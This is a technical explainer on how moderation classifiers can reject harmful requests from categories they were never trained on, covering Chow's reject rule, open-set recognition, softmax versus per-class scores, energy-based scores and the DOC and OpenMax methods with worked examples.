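# Detecting Misuse Categories That a Safety Classifier Was Not Trained On

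## Moderation classifiers, unseen harm categories and the option to reject

A moderation classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels messages as harmful or not and often identifies the kind of harm. Companies that run chatbots use one to screen both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Developers usually train it on labelled examples from a fixed list of harm categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm, but users also make harmful requests that are not on the list. An unseen harm category is a kind of harmful request with no labelled examples in the training data.

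One way to catch such requests is to give the classifier an extra output, "reject", for inputs that fit none of the classes it was trained on. A rejected request may go to a human reviewer or a slower model instead of being blocked, and the operator may still let it through.

### What the classifier takes in and returns

The input is a request, or a conversation including the chatbot's reply, sometimes with images. The output comes in one of three common forms.

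OpenAI's moderation service returns a separate score for each harm category. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described an early version with eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus severe subcategories of the first three. They replaced the last layer of a GPT language model with eight small networks, one per category, each with a single output. They found that this worked better than one network with eight outputs because the categories interfered with each other less. A message can score high on several categories at once, or on none. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. These add up to more than 1, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total. In the guide, OpenAI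 advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block.

Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned to give a single label, either "safe" or "unsafe". Its input is a list of categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot. The first word it generates is the label, and if that word is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The score is the probability of the first word. Since the probabilities for the next word sum to one, a higher probability of "unsafe" leaves less for "safe". To get a score for one category, the operator runs the model with only that category in the prompt.

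Other models judge content against a policy supplied with it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a developer's written policy and a message, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. *AdaGuard* (2026) applies the same idea as gpt-oss-safeguard to the behaviour of AI agents. A rule's identifier has no meaning outside the policy supplied with it, so the same label could stand for gambling in one policy and spam in another. Llama Guard partly belongs to this group because its category list is also part of the prompt.

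Fixed lists of harm categories are still in use. *UniGuard* (2026) compared its guardrail with both general safety classifiers (Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3) and models built to detect policy violations (PolicyGuard and DynaGuard). Supplying a policy also moves the list into the policy text, but someone still has to think of a harm before writing it down.

### A harm that is not on the list

A classifier with a fixed list of classes relies on the closed-world assumption that every input it receives after training belongs to one of the classes it was trained on. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state a stricter version, in which the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In moderation, the assumption fails fairly often because governments regulate new things, customers have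 rules that the developer never considered, or people find uses for chatbots that nobody had labelled.

This section's running example is a classifier trained to detect violence, hate and self-harm. It is given a user's request for help setting up an unlicensed online casino and finding people to bet there. The classifier has no output for gambling. Its scores may all be low, as they would be for a cake recipe, or one may be high by accident, for example because the request mentions people desperate to win back their losses.

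The case is close to a real one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers, and gives the example of a bank reporting gambling-facilitation requests that the guardrail had let through. On a test set drawn mostly from live traffic, the guardrail flagged 42.58% of harmful gambling requests before retraining, along with 17.79% of harmless ones. It presumably caught some of the harmful requests because they resembled harms it had been trained on, but it missed more than half. Between April and June 2026, the company had 15 new threats of various kinds to add.

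A moderation classifier with a fixed list of categories can do little better than chance on harms outside that list. Inan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service when its eleven categories included neither weapons nor drugs. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where a random scorer gets roughly the share of harmful examples in the test. Their full dataset has 166 weapons prompts, 566 drugs prompts and 7,228 safe ones, so random scoring would get about 0.02 on weapons and 0.07 on drugs. OpenAI's service got 0.035 and 0.085. On self-harm, which was on its list, it got 0.417, where random scoring would get about 0.01. OpenAI has since added categories for illicit advice, with and without violence.

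In some of Llama Guard's training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list in the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would enforce only the listed categories. This suits an operator who wants to switch categories off, but it also makes "safe" the intended answer for a harm nobody listed. Their list partly covers this gap with a criminal planning category for crimes that fit nowhere else, which might well include an unlicensed casino.

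The same limit appears in image moderation. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that LlavaGuard, which was trained on varied policies but a fixed set of categories, cannot recognise harmful categories outside that set.

Ming and colleagues distinguish two ways a request can be new. It is new in content when the harm is new but the wording is ordinary, as in the gambling case. It is new in form when a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar wording or format. For a filter that removes film spoilers, a plain sentence revealing how a novel ends would be new in content, while a film's ending told in mock-Shakespearean verse would be new in form. Among Sangfor's cases, gambling facilitation and two kinds of misinformation were new in content. Requests rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role-play or disguised in mathematical symbols were new in form.

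An unfamiliar format and an unfamiliar topic can cause opposite errors in a classifier. On role-play requests, the same Sangfor guardrail flagged 97.38% of the harmful ones but also 66.87% of the harmless ones. It flagged too much in the unfamiliar format, whereas it had flagged too little on the unfamiliar topic. This is one guardrail on two test sets, so the result may not generalize, but it is a reason not to assume that a detector of odd-looking text will also find new kinds of harm.

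### Where the reject option comes from

The idea of letting a classifier abstain is much older than chatbots. For machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the best expected result. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rejection rule and the tradeoff between error rate and rejection rate.

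The rule follows from comparing expected losses. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c, between 0 and 1. If the most likely class has probability p, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Rejecting has a lower loss when c is less than 1 − p, so the classifier should reject whenever p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier answers only if p is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. With three classes, p is always at least one third, so the rule never rejects anything if c is greater than two thirds.

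Chow's rule is the best possible rule when the probabilities are correct and every input belongs to a known class. Dubuisson and Masson pointed out this limitation in 1993. According to Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, they distinguished ambiguity rejection, for inputs that lie between known classes, from distance rejection, for inputs far from all of them. They applied distance rejection when an input's mixture density, which measures how common similar inputs are across all the known classes together, fell below a threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) keeps this distinction but uses the term novelty rejection for distance rejection.

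A simple example shows why Chow's rule covers only ambiguity. Two equally common classes lie on a line, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, one centred at 0 and the other at 4. The probability of a class at any point is its share of the total density there.

| Position of the input | Probability of the likelier class | Mixture density | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | Density threshold of 0.001 |
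|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre of a class) | 0.9997 | 0.20 | accept | accept |
| 2 (halfway between) | 0.50 | 0.054 | reject | accept |
| −10 (far from both) | almost exactly 1 | about 4 × 10⁻²³ | accept | reject |

An input at −10 is extremely unlikely under both classes, but far more likely under the class centred at 0 than under the other. Dividing by the total keeps the ratio of the two likelihoods and discards how small they both were, so the class centred at 0 gets a higher probability at −10 than at its own centre. Chow's rule can still reject an unfamiliar input if the known classes happen to fit it about equally badly, but nothing in the rule ensures this.

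Suppose the classifier in the running example has to pick one of its three categories. A threat that contains a slur lies between violence and hate, and Chow's rule may reasonably reject it. The casino request belongs to none of the three, so it needs distance rejection. Le Capitaine and Frélicot note that scores computed from the distance to each class are often easier to use for this, because they do not have to sum to one and can therefore all be low at once.

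Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the wider problem its formal definition, working on objects and faces in images. In closed-set recognition the developer knows every test class at training time. In open-set recognition new classes turn up in testing, and the classifier has to name a known class or say that the input is unknown. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

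openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are those the classifier must identify. Counting only harm categories, the running example has three training classes, three target classes and, with gambling added, four testing classes, which gives an openness of about 7%. With 20 testing classes in total, openness would be about 49%. Nobody knows the number of testing classes for a live service, so the formula is more useful for designing experiments than for describing traffic.

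Their more lasting contribution is probably the idea of open space risk. An ordinary linear classifier divides the space of possible inputs with a plane and labels everything on one side "dog", including raccoons and other inputs far from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues defined the risk as the share of the space labelled "dog" that lies far from the training examples, and asked for classifiers that keep this share small while also making few errors on known data. Their own method adds a second plane, so that the label covers only the slab between the two.

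Detecting classes absent from the training data overlaps heavily with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Salehi and colleagues treat the two as nearly the same task when a classifier has several known classes, with OOD detection covering a broader range of problems. The distinction matters for moderation because a harmless request on a new topic may also be OOD.

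### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores each request for how unfamiliar it is and, at some threshold, flags 11 of the 20 gambling requests and 5 of the 100 harmless ones in a test set. Its recall, the share of harmful inputs it flags, is 55%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is 5%. Neither rate depends on how common harm is, but the reviewers' workload does. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. At that frequency, 10,000 prompts would contain about 4 cases of self-harm, while a 5% false positive rate would add about 500 false alarms.

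AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The test set has 20 × 100 = 2,000 possible pairs of one gambling request and one harmless request. If the gambling request scores higher in 1,760 of them, the AUROC is 0.88.

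FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. If gambling requests are the positives, the detector has to catch 19 of the 20. If it also flags 30 of the 100 harmless requests at that threshold, the FPR95 is 30%. Some papers instead count the familiar inputs as positives. The threshold then has to let 95 of the 100 harmless requests pass as familiar, which is the threshold from the start of the example. At that threshold, 9 of the 20 gambling requests also pass, so the FPR95 is 45% for the same detector and the same scores. AUROC is 0.88 either way, as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

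## How softmax and independent scores treat an unfamiliar request

Chow's rule can accept an input that is far from every known class, because dividing each class's score by the total removes information about how poorly all the classes fit. Many neural classifiers do the same kind of division in their last step. So whether a classifier can reject the casino request depends partly on how it turns its raw outputs into probabilities.

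### Two ways to turn logits into scores

A neural classifier first converts a request into a list of numbers, called features. It then uses these to compute a logit for each class, a raw number that can be positive or negative. The logit is usually linear in the features, meaning that the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight for that class, adds up the results and adds a constant.

Softmax turns all the logits together into probabilities that sum to one. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ:

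softmax probability of class k = exp(zₖ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

An independent per-class score uses the sigmoid function, which takes one logit and ignores the rest:

independent score of class k = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−zₖ))

Adding the same constant c to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Since exp(z + c) equals exp(c) × exp(z), the numerator and every term in the denominator are multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. With a sigmoid, a higher logit always gives a higher score, so adding a positive c raises every score.

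Suppose the classifier for violence, hate and self-harm receives a threat and then the casino request, and every logit is 8 lower for the casino request.

| | Violence | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: logits | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Threat: softmax | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Threat: independent scores | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Casino request: logits | −4 | −6 | −6.5 |
| Casino request: softmax | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
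| Casino request: independent scores | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Softmax gives the casino request the same violence score as the threat. With independent scores, the casino request scores close to zero in all three categories, so a rule that rejects anything scoring below 0.5 in every category would reject it, along with the cake recipe.

### What each kind of training rewards

These numbers are only illustrative. Developers train softmax classifiers and independent-score classifiers with different losses, where a loss is the quantity that training tries to minimize, so the two classifiers would produce different logits for the same request.

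The usual loss for softmax is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability assigned to the correct class. If violence is the correct label for the threat, its loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. A violent message with the logits −4, −6 and −6.5 would have the same loss. The loss depends only on the differences between logits, so training doesn't directly push the logits of familiar messages toward any particular level.

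One-vs-rest training adds up a separate loss for each class:

loss = −log(score of the correct class) − the sum of log(1 − score) over the other classes

For the threat, this comes to about 3.85, nearly all of it because the scores for hate and self-harm are too high. Logits of 4, −4 and −4 would reduce it to 0.05. So a one-vs-rest classifier would probably not give the threat the logits in the table, unless people had also labelled similar messages as hate and self-harm.

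The difference grows as training continues. Suppose softmax training has raised the threat's violence logit to 10 and left its hate logit at 2. The softmax probability of hate is now 0.0003. Softmax training lowers a wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability, so it almost stops lowering the hate logit. The independent score for hate would still be 0.88, so one-vs-rest training would keep lowering it. Jang and Kim (2021), in *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition*, argue that softmax networks therefore learn little about what separates a class from examples that do not match it. Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, similarly explain that cross-entropy measures the relative values of the logits, while the one-vs-rest loss measures their absolute values and moves them towards uniformly high or low levels across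 all examples.

The two methods also treat harmless training messages differently. In one-vs-rest training, a cake recipe is a negative example for every harm category, so it pushes all three logits down. A softmax over three harm categories has no correct class for the recipe, so the developer has to add a "safe" class, and the classifier may then assign the casino request to it.

Neither softmax training nor independent-score training includes a gambling request. The violence score is trained to be low on hate, self-harm and harmless messages, but whether it is also low on the casino request depends on how well that training generalizes. DOC, a text classifier with independent scores, fits a threshold for each class to make rejection stricter.

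### High scores far from the training data

When the logits are linear, a threshold on an independent score accepts everything on one side of a plane through feature space. This weakness, the half-space problem, is a case of the open space risk that Scheirer and colleagues described.

A classifier with two features, one for talk of injury and one for talk of money, might compute its violence logit as 2 × injury − 4. The violent training examples cluster around an injury value of 3 and a money value of 0, where the score is 0.88. A request with injury 3 and money 50 also scores 0.88, although no training example is near it. At injury 30, ten times the typical value, the score is almost exactly 1.

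Jang and Kim (2020) pointed out in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* that a threshold on a score from a linear logit still assigns a class regions that contain none of its examples. They replaced each linear logit with a small neural network, which can curve the boundary around the examples.

Bending the boundary does not settle what happens far away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. Their argument then goes as follows:

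1. Take an input and multiply it by a larger and larger number, so that it moves outwards in a straight line.
2. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two logits have identical weights in that region, one of them pulls ahead of the others in almost every direction, and the gap grows without limit.
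4. The softmax probability of that class therefore approaches 1.

The theorem concerns softmax, but the third step also implies that, along such a line, each independent score approaches 0 if its logit is falling and 1 if its logit is rising. Independent scores can therefore all approach 0, which softmax probabilities cannot, but the architecture does not ensure that they will. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes keeping softmax and adding a class designed to dominate the original classes far from the training data.

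It is uncertain how much this matters for moderation. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) makes the same point about text, since a chatbot user cannot multiply a word by a thousand. The theorem also does not cover the attention layers of language models. The half-space problem in the features remains, but how far real requests stray into the empty part of the space has to be measured.

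### Safe/unsafe classifiers

A classifier with only two classes gains nothing from a switch to the sigmoid. Divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula for "unsafe" by exp(z of unsafe):

softmax probability of unsafe = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(z of unsafe − z of safe)))

This is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives a version of this derivation and credits it to Bridle (1990). If the casino request gets a logit of 3 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.12. Logits of −5 and −7 also give 0.12. A model with a single logit and a sigmoid would output the difference, −2, directly.

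Giving "safe" and "unsafe" separate sigmoids does not let an unfamiliar request score low on both, because every training example that should score high on one should score low on the other. With linear logits on the same features, the best weights for "safe" are the exact negatives of the best weights for "unsafe", so the two scores sum to one, as they do with softmax. One-vs-rest training needs several classes, or examples that belong to none, before its scores can provide information that softmax scores do not.

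Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, treat an independent score as a softmax over two logits, the class's own and a fixed 0. Because the 0 stays fixed, the score depends on the level of the class's logit. Adding the same constant to every class's logit therefore changes the independent scores, but would leave a softmax over the classes unchanged.

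The raw logits of a two-class softmax still contain more information than the difference between them. The same is true of a language model that writes its verdict as a word, such as Llama Guard. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), which scores scientific hypotheses with a language model, notes that two texts with the same softmax probability can have different raw logits. An operator with access to the logits can use this extra information without retraining the model.

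### Maximum logit and energy

The standard familiarity score for a softmax classifier is the highest probability it assigns to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this score as a baseline, with the warning that the value is misleading on its own. The score can still rank inputs usefully if unfamiliar ones tend to get somewhat lower values.

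One alternative is to skip softmax and use the maximum logit, which is 4 for the threat and −4 for the casino request. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this because softmax also gives low probabilities to familiar inputs that resemble several classes. Suppose the developer splits violence into threats and incitement, and a familiar message gets logits of 4 for threats, 4 for incitement and 1.5 for hate. Its top softmax probability is only 0.48, compared with 0.82 for the casino request, but its maximum logit is still 4.

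The energy score uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The sum is the denominator of softmax, so its size is lost in the division. For the threat, the sum is 54.60 + 7.39 + 4.48 = 66.47, so E is −4.20. For the casino request, it is 0.0223, so E is +3.80. Higher energy indicates a less familiar request, and the difference of 8 between the two energies is the constant that cancels out in softmax.

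*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) showed that the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. This sum is −4.20 + 4 for the threat and 3.80 − 4 for the casino request, both about −0.20. In the paper's experiments, familiar inputs tended to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two partly cancelled when added. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It gave a familiar photograph a top softmax probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

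The three scores are closely related. Call the maximum logit M, and let R be the logarithm of the sum of exp(z − M) over all classes. R is near 0 when one class is far ahead and reaches log n when all n classes tie. Then:

- the negative energy is M + R
- the maximum logit is M
- the logarithm of the top softmax probability is −R

With three classes R is at most 1.1, so energy and maximum logit can never differ by much for a moderation classifier with a short list of categories. When they rank two requests differently, energy can be the less accurate score. A familiar request with logits 4, −2 and −2 has an energy of about −4.0. An unfamiliar one that touches on every category a little, with logits 3.5, 2.8 and 2.8, has an energy of about −4.2 and so looks more familiar. Maximum logit and softmax both rank this pair correctly. The problem may not be rare, since *Revisiting Logit Distributions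 for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that unfamiliar inputs tend to have a lower maximum logit but higher remaining logits.

### Why the level of the logits carries information

A softmax classifier's loss ignores a constant added to every logit, so it is not obvious that the maximum logit or energy should work, since both depend on the logits' overall level. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) called this level an extra degree of freedom, interpreted it as a measure of how common an input is, and trained a classifier to make it one. Even so, their density score had an AUROC of only 0.67 on house numbers, against 0.93 for the top softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. On photographs of celebrities the density score did better, with 0.75 against 0.62.

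In an ordinary classifier, the information seems to come from the size of the features. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tracked feature size while training on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Features started at about the same overall size for all images, then grew much more for the known classes than for the four unseen ones. They argue that larger features reduce the loss on easy examples by widening the gaps between logits, but a confident mistake on a hard example raises the loss sharply, so the network keeps the features of hard examples small. It then treats images of an unseen class much like hard examples.

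The casino request in the table is the worst case for softmax because all its logits are shifted by the same amount. Smaller features instead shrink the logits towards zero, which lowers softmax confidence. Halving the threat's logits to 2, 1 and 0.75, for example, lowers its top softmax probability from 0.82 to 0.60. This helps to explain why Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 on image benchmarks, and that methods designed to do better usually added only 0.01 to 0.05.

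The measured gains from using logits vary accordingly. Hendrycks and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 on a classifier with 365 scene categories, but only from 0.901 to 0.902 on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues used energy to cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 33%, counting familiar images as positives, but AUROC rose by only 0.01. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared three image networks and found that softmax worked best on one, maximum logit on another and energy on the third. There is less evidence for text, but *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found that energy separated unfamiliar user requests from familiar ones better than softmax did in the same classifier.

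For classifiers with independent scores, the choice is clearer. Wang and colleagues summed log(1 + exp(z)), the negative of each label's energy, over all labels. The sum is 7.85 for the threat and 0.02 for the casino request. If the labels were independent, it would be −log of the probability that none of them applies. That probability would be 0.0004 for the threat and 0.98 for the casino request. On photographs that can contain several of 80 kinds of object, the sum had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the maximum logit and 0.74 for softmax applied to the same logits. An operator whose moderation classifier already has independent scores should therefore not convert them to softmax to detect unfamiliar requests.

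### Distance-based logits

Reading the logits differently does not solve the half-space problem, because a linear logit can itself be high far from the data. One remedy is to change how the classifier computes them. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty*, tested logits equal to minus the distance between the input's features and a learned centre for each class. Such a logit is 0 at the centre and falls in every direction. Since the sigmoid of 0 is only 0.5, they doubled it:

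score of class k = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(distance to the centre of class k))

A threshold of 0.5 now accepts only inputs within a distance of 1.1 from the centre, a ball instead of half the space.

The new logits work only with independent scores. The discussion of Chow's rule used two classes centred at 0 and 4 on a line, and we can use them again to compare three ways of scoring the class at 0.

| Position of the input | Linear logit, sigmoid | Distance-based logits, softmax | Distance-based logit, independent score |
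|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (its centre) | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 (halfway) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| −10 (far from both) | almost exactly 1 | 0.98 | 0.00009 |

At −10 the distances to the two centres are 10 and 14, and at 0 they are 0 and 4. Softmax depends only on the difference, which is 4 in both cases, so it gives both points the same probability and the benefit of using distances is lost. Padhy and colleagues observed this in a toy example with ten classes, where softmax on distances produced unbounded regions of uniform confidence, while independent scores were high only around the training data.

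Results on real data were mixed. Distance-based independent scores gave better-calibrated probabilities on corrupted images and did well on a task of classifying users' intents from text. But their AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was poor, because familiar images that the classifier got wrong scored about as low as unfamiliar ones. The method was also hard to train from scratch on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, though a list of harm categories is far shorter.

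A ball around each centre is useful only if unfamiliar requests have different features from familiar ones. A network that has learned to tell violence, hate and self-harm from ordinary chat may give the casino request nearly the same features as a request for help opening a restaurant, and then no function of the logits can separate them. Pearce and colleagues estimated how often this happens by comparing softmax confidence with a density estimate on the last layer's features. In image networks trained from scratch, they attributed 4.2 points of lost AUROC mainly to softmax being confident away from the training data, and 7.4 points to overlapping features. In networks fine-tuned from a pre-trained model, the overlap almost vanished. This is encouraging for moderation classifiers built on pre-trained language models, but the unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets, and a gambling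 request differs much less from other requests than a photograph of a flower does from a medical scan.

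## Per-class rejection thresholds and how they compare in experiments

A classifier with independent class scores rejects an input when every score falls below a threshold, usually 0.5 by default. But one-vs-rest training pushes the scores of most familiar examples close to 1, which leaves a gap between 0.5 and about 0.9 where few training examples fall. At the default threshold, the classifier accepts an unfamiliar request that scores 0.7 for violence. *DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) narrowed the gap by fitting a separate threshold to each class.

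### How DOC fits its thresholds

DOC (deep open classification) is a convolutional network that computes one logit per known class for each document. It applies a sigmoid to each logit instead of a softmax across all of them, and Shu and colleagues trained it with the one-vs-rest loss. DOC rejects a document if every class's score is below that class's threshold. Otherwise it returns the class with the highest score.

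The thresholds come from the training examples. For violence, the steps are:

1. Collect the violence scores of the violent training examples. Suppose there are four, with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90.
2. Mirror each score around 1, which adds 1.01, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.10. These values are not probabilities. They supply the right half of a bell curve centred on 1, with the real scores as its left half.
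3. Compute the standard deviation σ of all eight values. Their squared distances from 1 average 0.0034, so σ is about 0.058.
4. Set the threshold to t = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ), which is about 0.83.

In a normal distribution, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so this threshold should reject few familiar examples if their scores follow the assumed curve. It rejects the request that scored 0.7, unless that request passes another category's threshold.

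The fit is sensitive to how well the network has learned its training data. If it scores nearly every violent example at 0.999, σ is about 0.001 and the threshold rises to 0.997, so a new violent message that scores 0.98 is rejected. Fitting σ to held-out examples should reduce this risk. Labelling errors lower the threshold. If about 3% of a category's training examples score close to 0, σ exceeds 0.167 and the threshold falls back to 0.5. This could easily happen with hate, because its labels are so open to dispute.

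DOC also returns only one class, which is a problem for moderation. Suppose the thresholds are 0.83 for violence and 0.70 for hate, and a message scores 0.80 for violence and 0.75 for hate. DOC labels it as violence, although only the hate score passed its threshold. A moderation service would do better to report every category that passes and reject only when none does.

Raising a threshold moves a class's boundary without bending it, so the half-space problem remains. In the earlier example with a violence logit of 2 × injury − 4, a threshold of 0.5 accepts every request with an injury value above 2, and a threshold of 0.83 accepts those above about 2.8. The request with injury 3 and money 50 is still accepted as violence. *SLOVA* (Wójcik, Grela and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem of Hein and colleagues to independent scores. If each of K logits is equally likely to rise or fall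 far from the training data, the highest score approaches 1 with probability 1 − 1/2ᴷ. That is 88% for three categories and 99.6% for eight, so adding categories makes it more likely that at least one of them accepts a very distant input.

### OpenMax

The main rival to DOC in 2017 was OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed for image classifiers that already had a softmax. It leaves the network unchanged and adds a "reject" class afterwards:

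1. For each class, average the logits of the training examples that the network classified correctly. The result is a typical pattern of logits for that class. A shark, for instance, also gets fairly high logits for other sharks and large fish.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, use the curve to estimate the probability that it is an outlier for each of its highest-ranked classes.
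4. Remove a matching share of each of those logits, and give the total removed to the "reject" class.
5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "reject". Reject the input if "reject" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose an input has the same logits as the threat (4, 2 and 1.5) but an unusual pattern, and OpenMax gives it a 0.9 probability of being an outlier for violence. If OpenMax adjusts only that class, the violence logit falls to 0.4 and "reject" gets 3.6. Softmax then gives "reject" a probability of 0.73. This method can fail when the logits are negative, as they are for the casino request (−4, −6 and −6.5). Removing 90% of −4 raises the violence logit to −0.4 and gives "reject" −3.6, so OpenMax accepts the request as violence with a probability of 0.96. The outcome depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax training doesn't determine.

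Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used 80,000 test images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which the network classifies with confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a modest gain of about 4.3 percentage points. Half of the unfamiliar images in this test were fooling images.

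### DOC's results on newsgroups and product reviews

Shu and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, which has about 1,000 documents on each of 20 topics, and a collection of Amazon reviews, which has 1,000 reviews for each of 50 kinds of product. They trained each classifier on 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes and tested it on documents from all the classes. With 25% of the newsgroups, for example, a classifier was trained on five topics and had to reject documents on the other 15. They repeated this with ten random choices of classes and averaged the results.

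Their measure was macro-F1. The F1 score of a class combines its precision P, the share of documents given that label that belong to it, with its recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the known classes and "reject". The comparison also included cbsSVM, an older method that draws a ball-like boundary around each class.

| Macro-F1, in % | Newsgroups: 25% seen | 50% | 75% | Reviews: 25% seen | 50% | 75% |
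|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cbsSVM | 59.3 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 61.5 | 58.6 |
| OpenMax | 35.7 | 59.9 | 76.2 | 41.6 | 57.0 | 64.2 |
| DOC, thresholds of 0.5 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| DOC, fitted thresholds | 82.3 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 66.6 |

The fitted thresholds helped most when the classifier had seen few of the classes. With 25% of classes seen, they added 6.4 points on newsgroups and 10.1 on reviews, but with 75% seen, they lost 1.2 points on newsgroups and gained 0.4 on reviews. A stricter threshold increases precision but reduces recall on known classes, which is worthwhile when most test documents are unfamiliar. If most of the harmful requests that a moderation service receives belong to known categories, the 75% results are probably the better guide, and fitting the thresholds made little difference in them.

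The large gap between DOC and OpenMax is less informative than it looks, because OpenMax was probably rejecting very little. With five of 20 newsgroup topics known, a classifier could label every document from those topics correctly but never reject anything. Three quarters of the documents under each label would then be wrong, so each known class would have an F1 of about 0.40 and "reject" would have an F1 of 0. The macro-F1 would be about 33%, close to OpenMax's 35.7%. Shu and colleagues ran OpenMax with default settings chosen for images, since tuning it requires examples from unseen classes, which they did not allow.

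The experiments also left out the simplest baseline, an ordinary softmax classifier with a threshold on its top probability. So the results show that one-vs-rest training with sigmoids can work well on text, but not how much better it is than softmax.

### Comparisons with softmax

Jang and Kim later included both methods in tests on images. They trained networks on handwritten digits and added an equal number of characters from other alphabets as unknowns. Softmax had a macro-F1 of 0.592, OpenMax 0.680 and DOC 0.863. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and unrelated photographs as unknowns, the averages were 0.645 for softmax, 0.667 for OpenMax and 0.756 for DOC.

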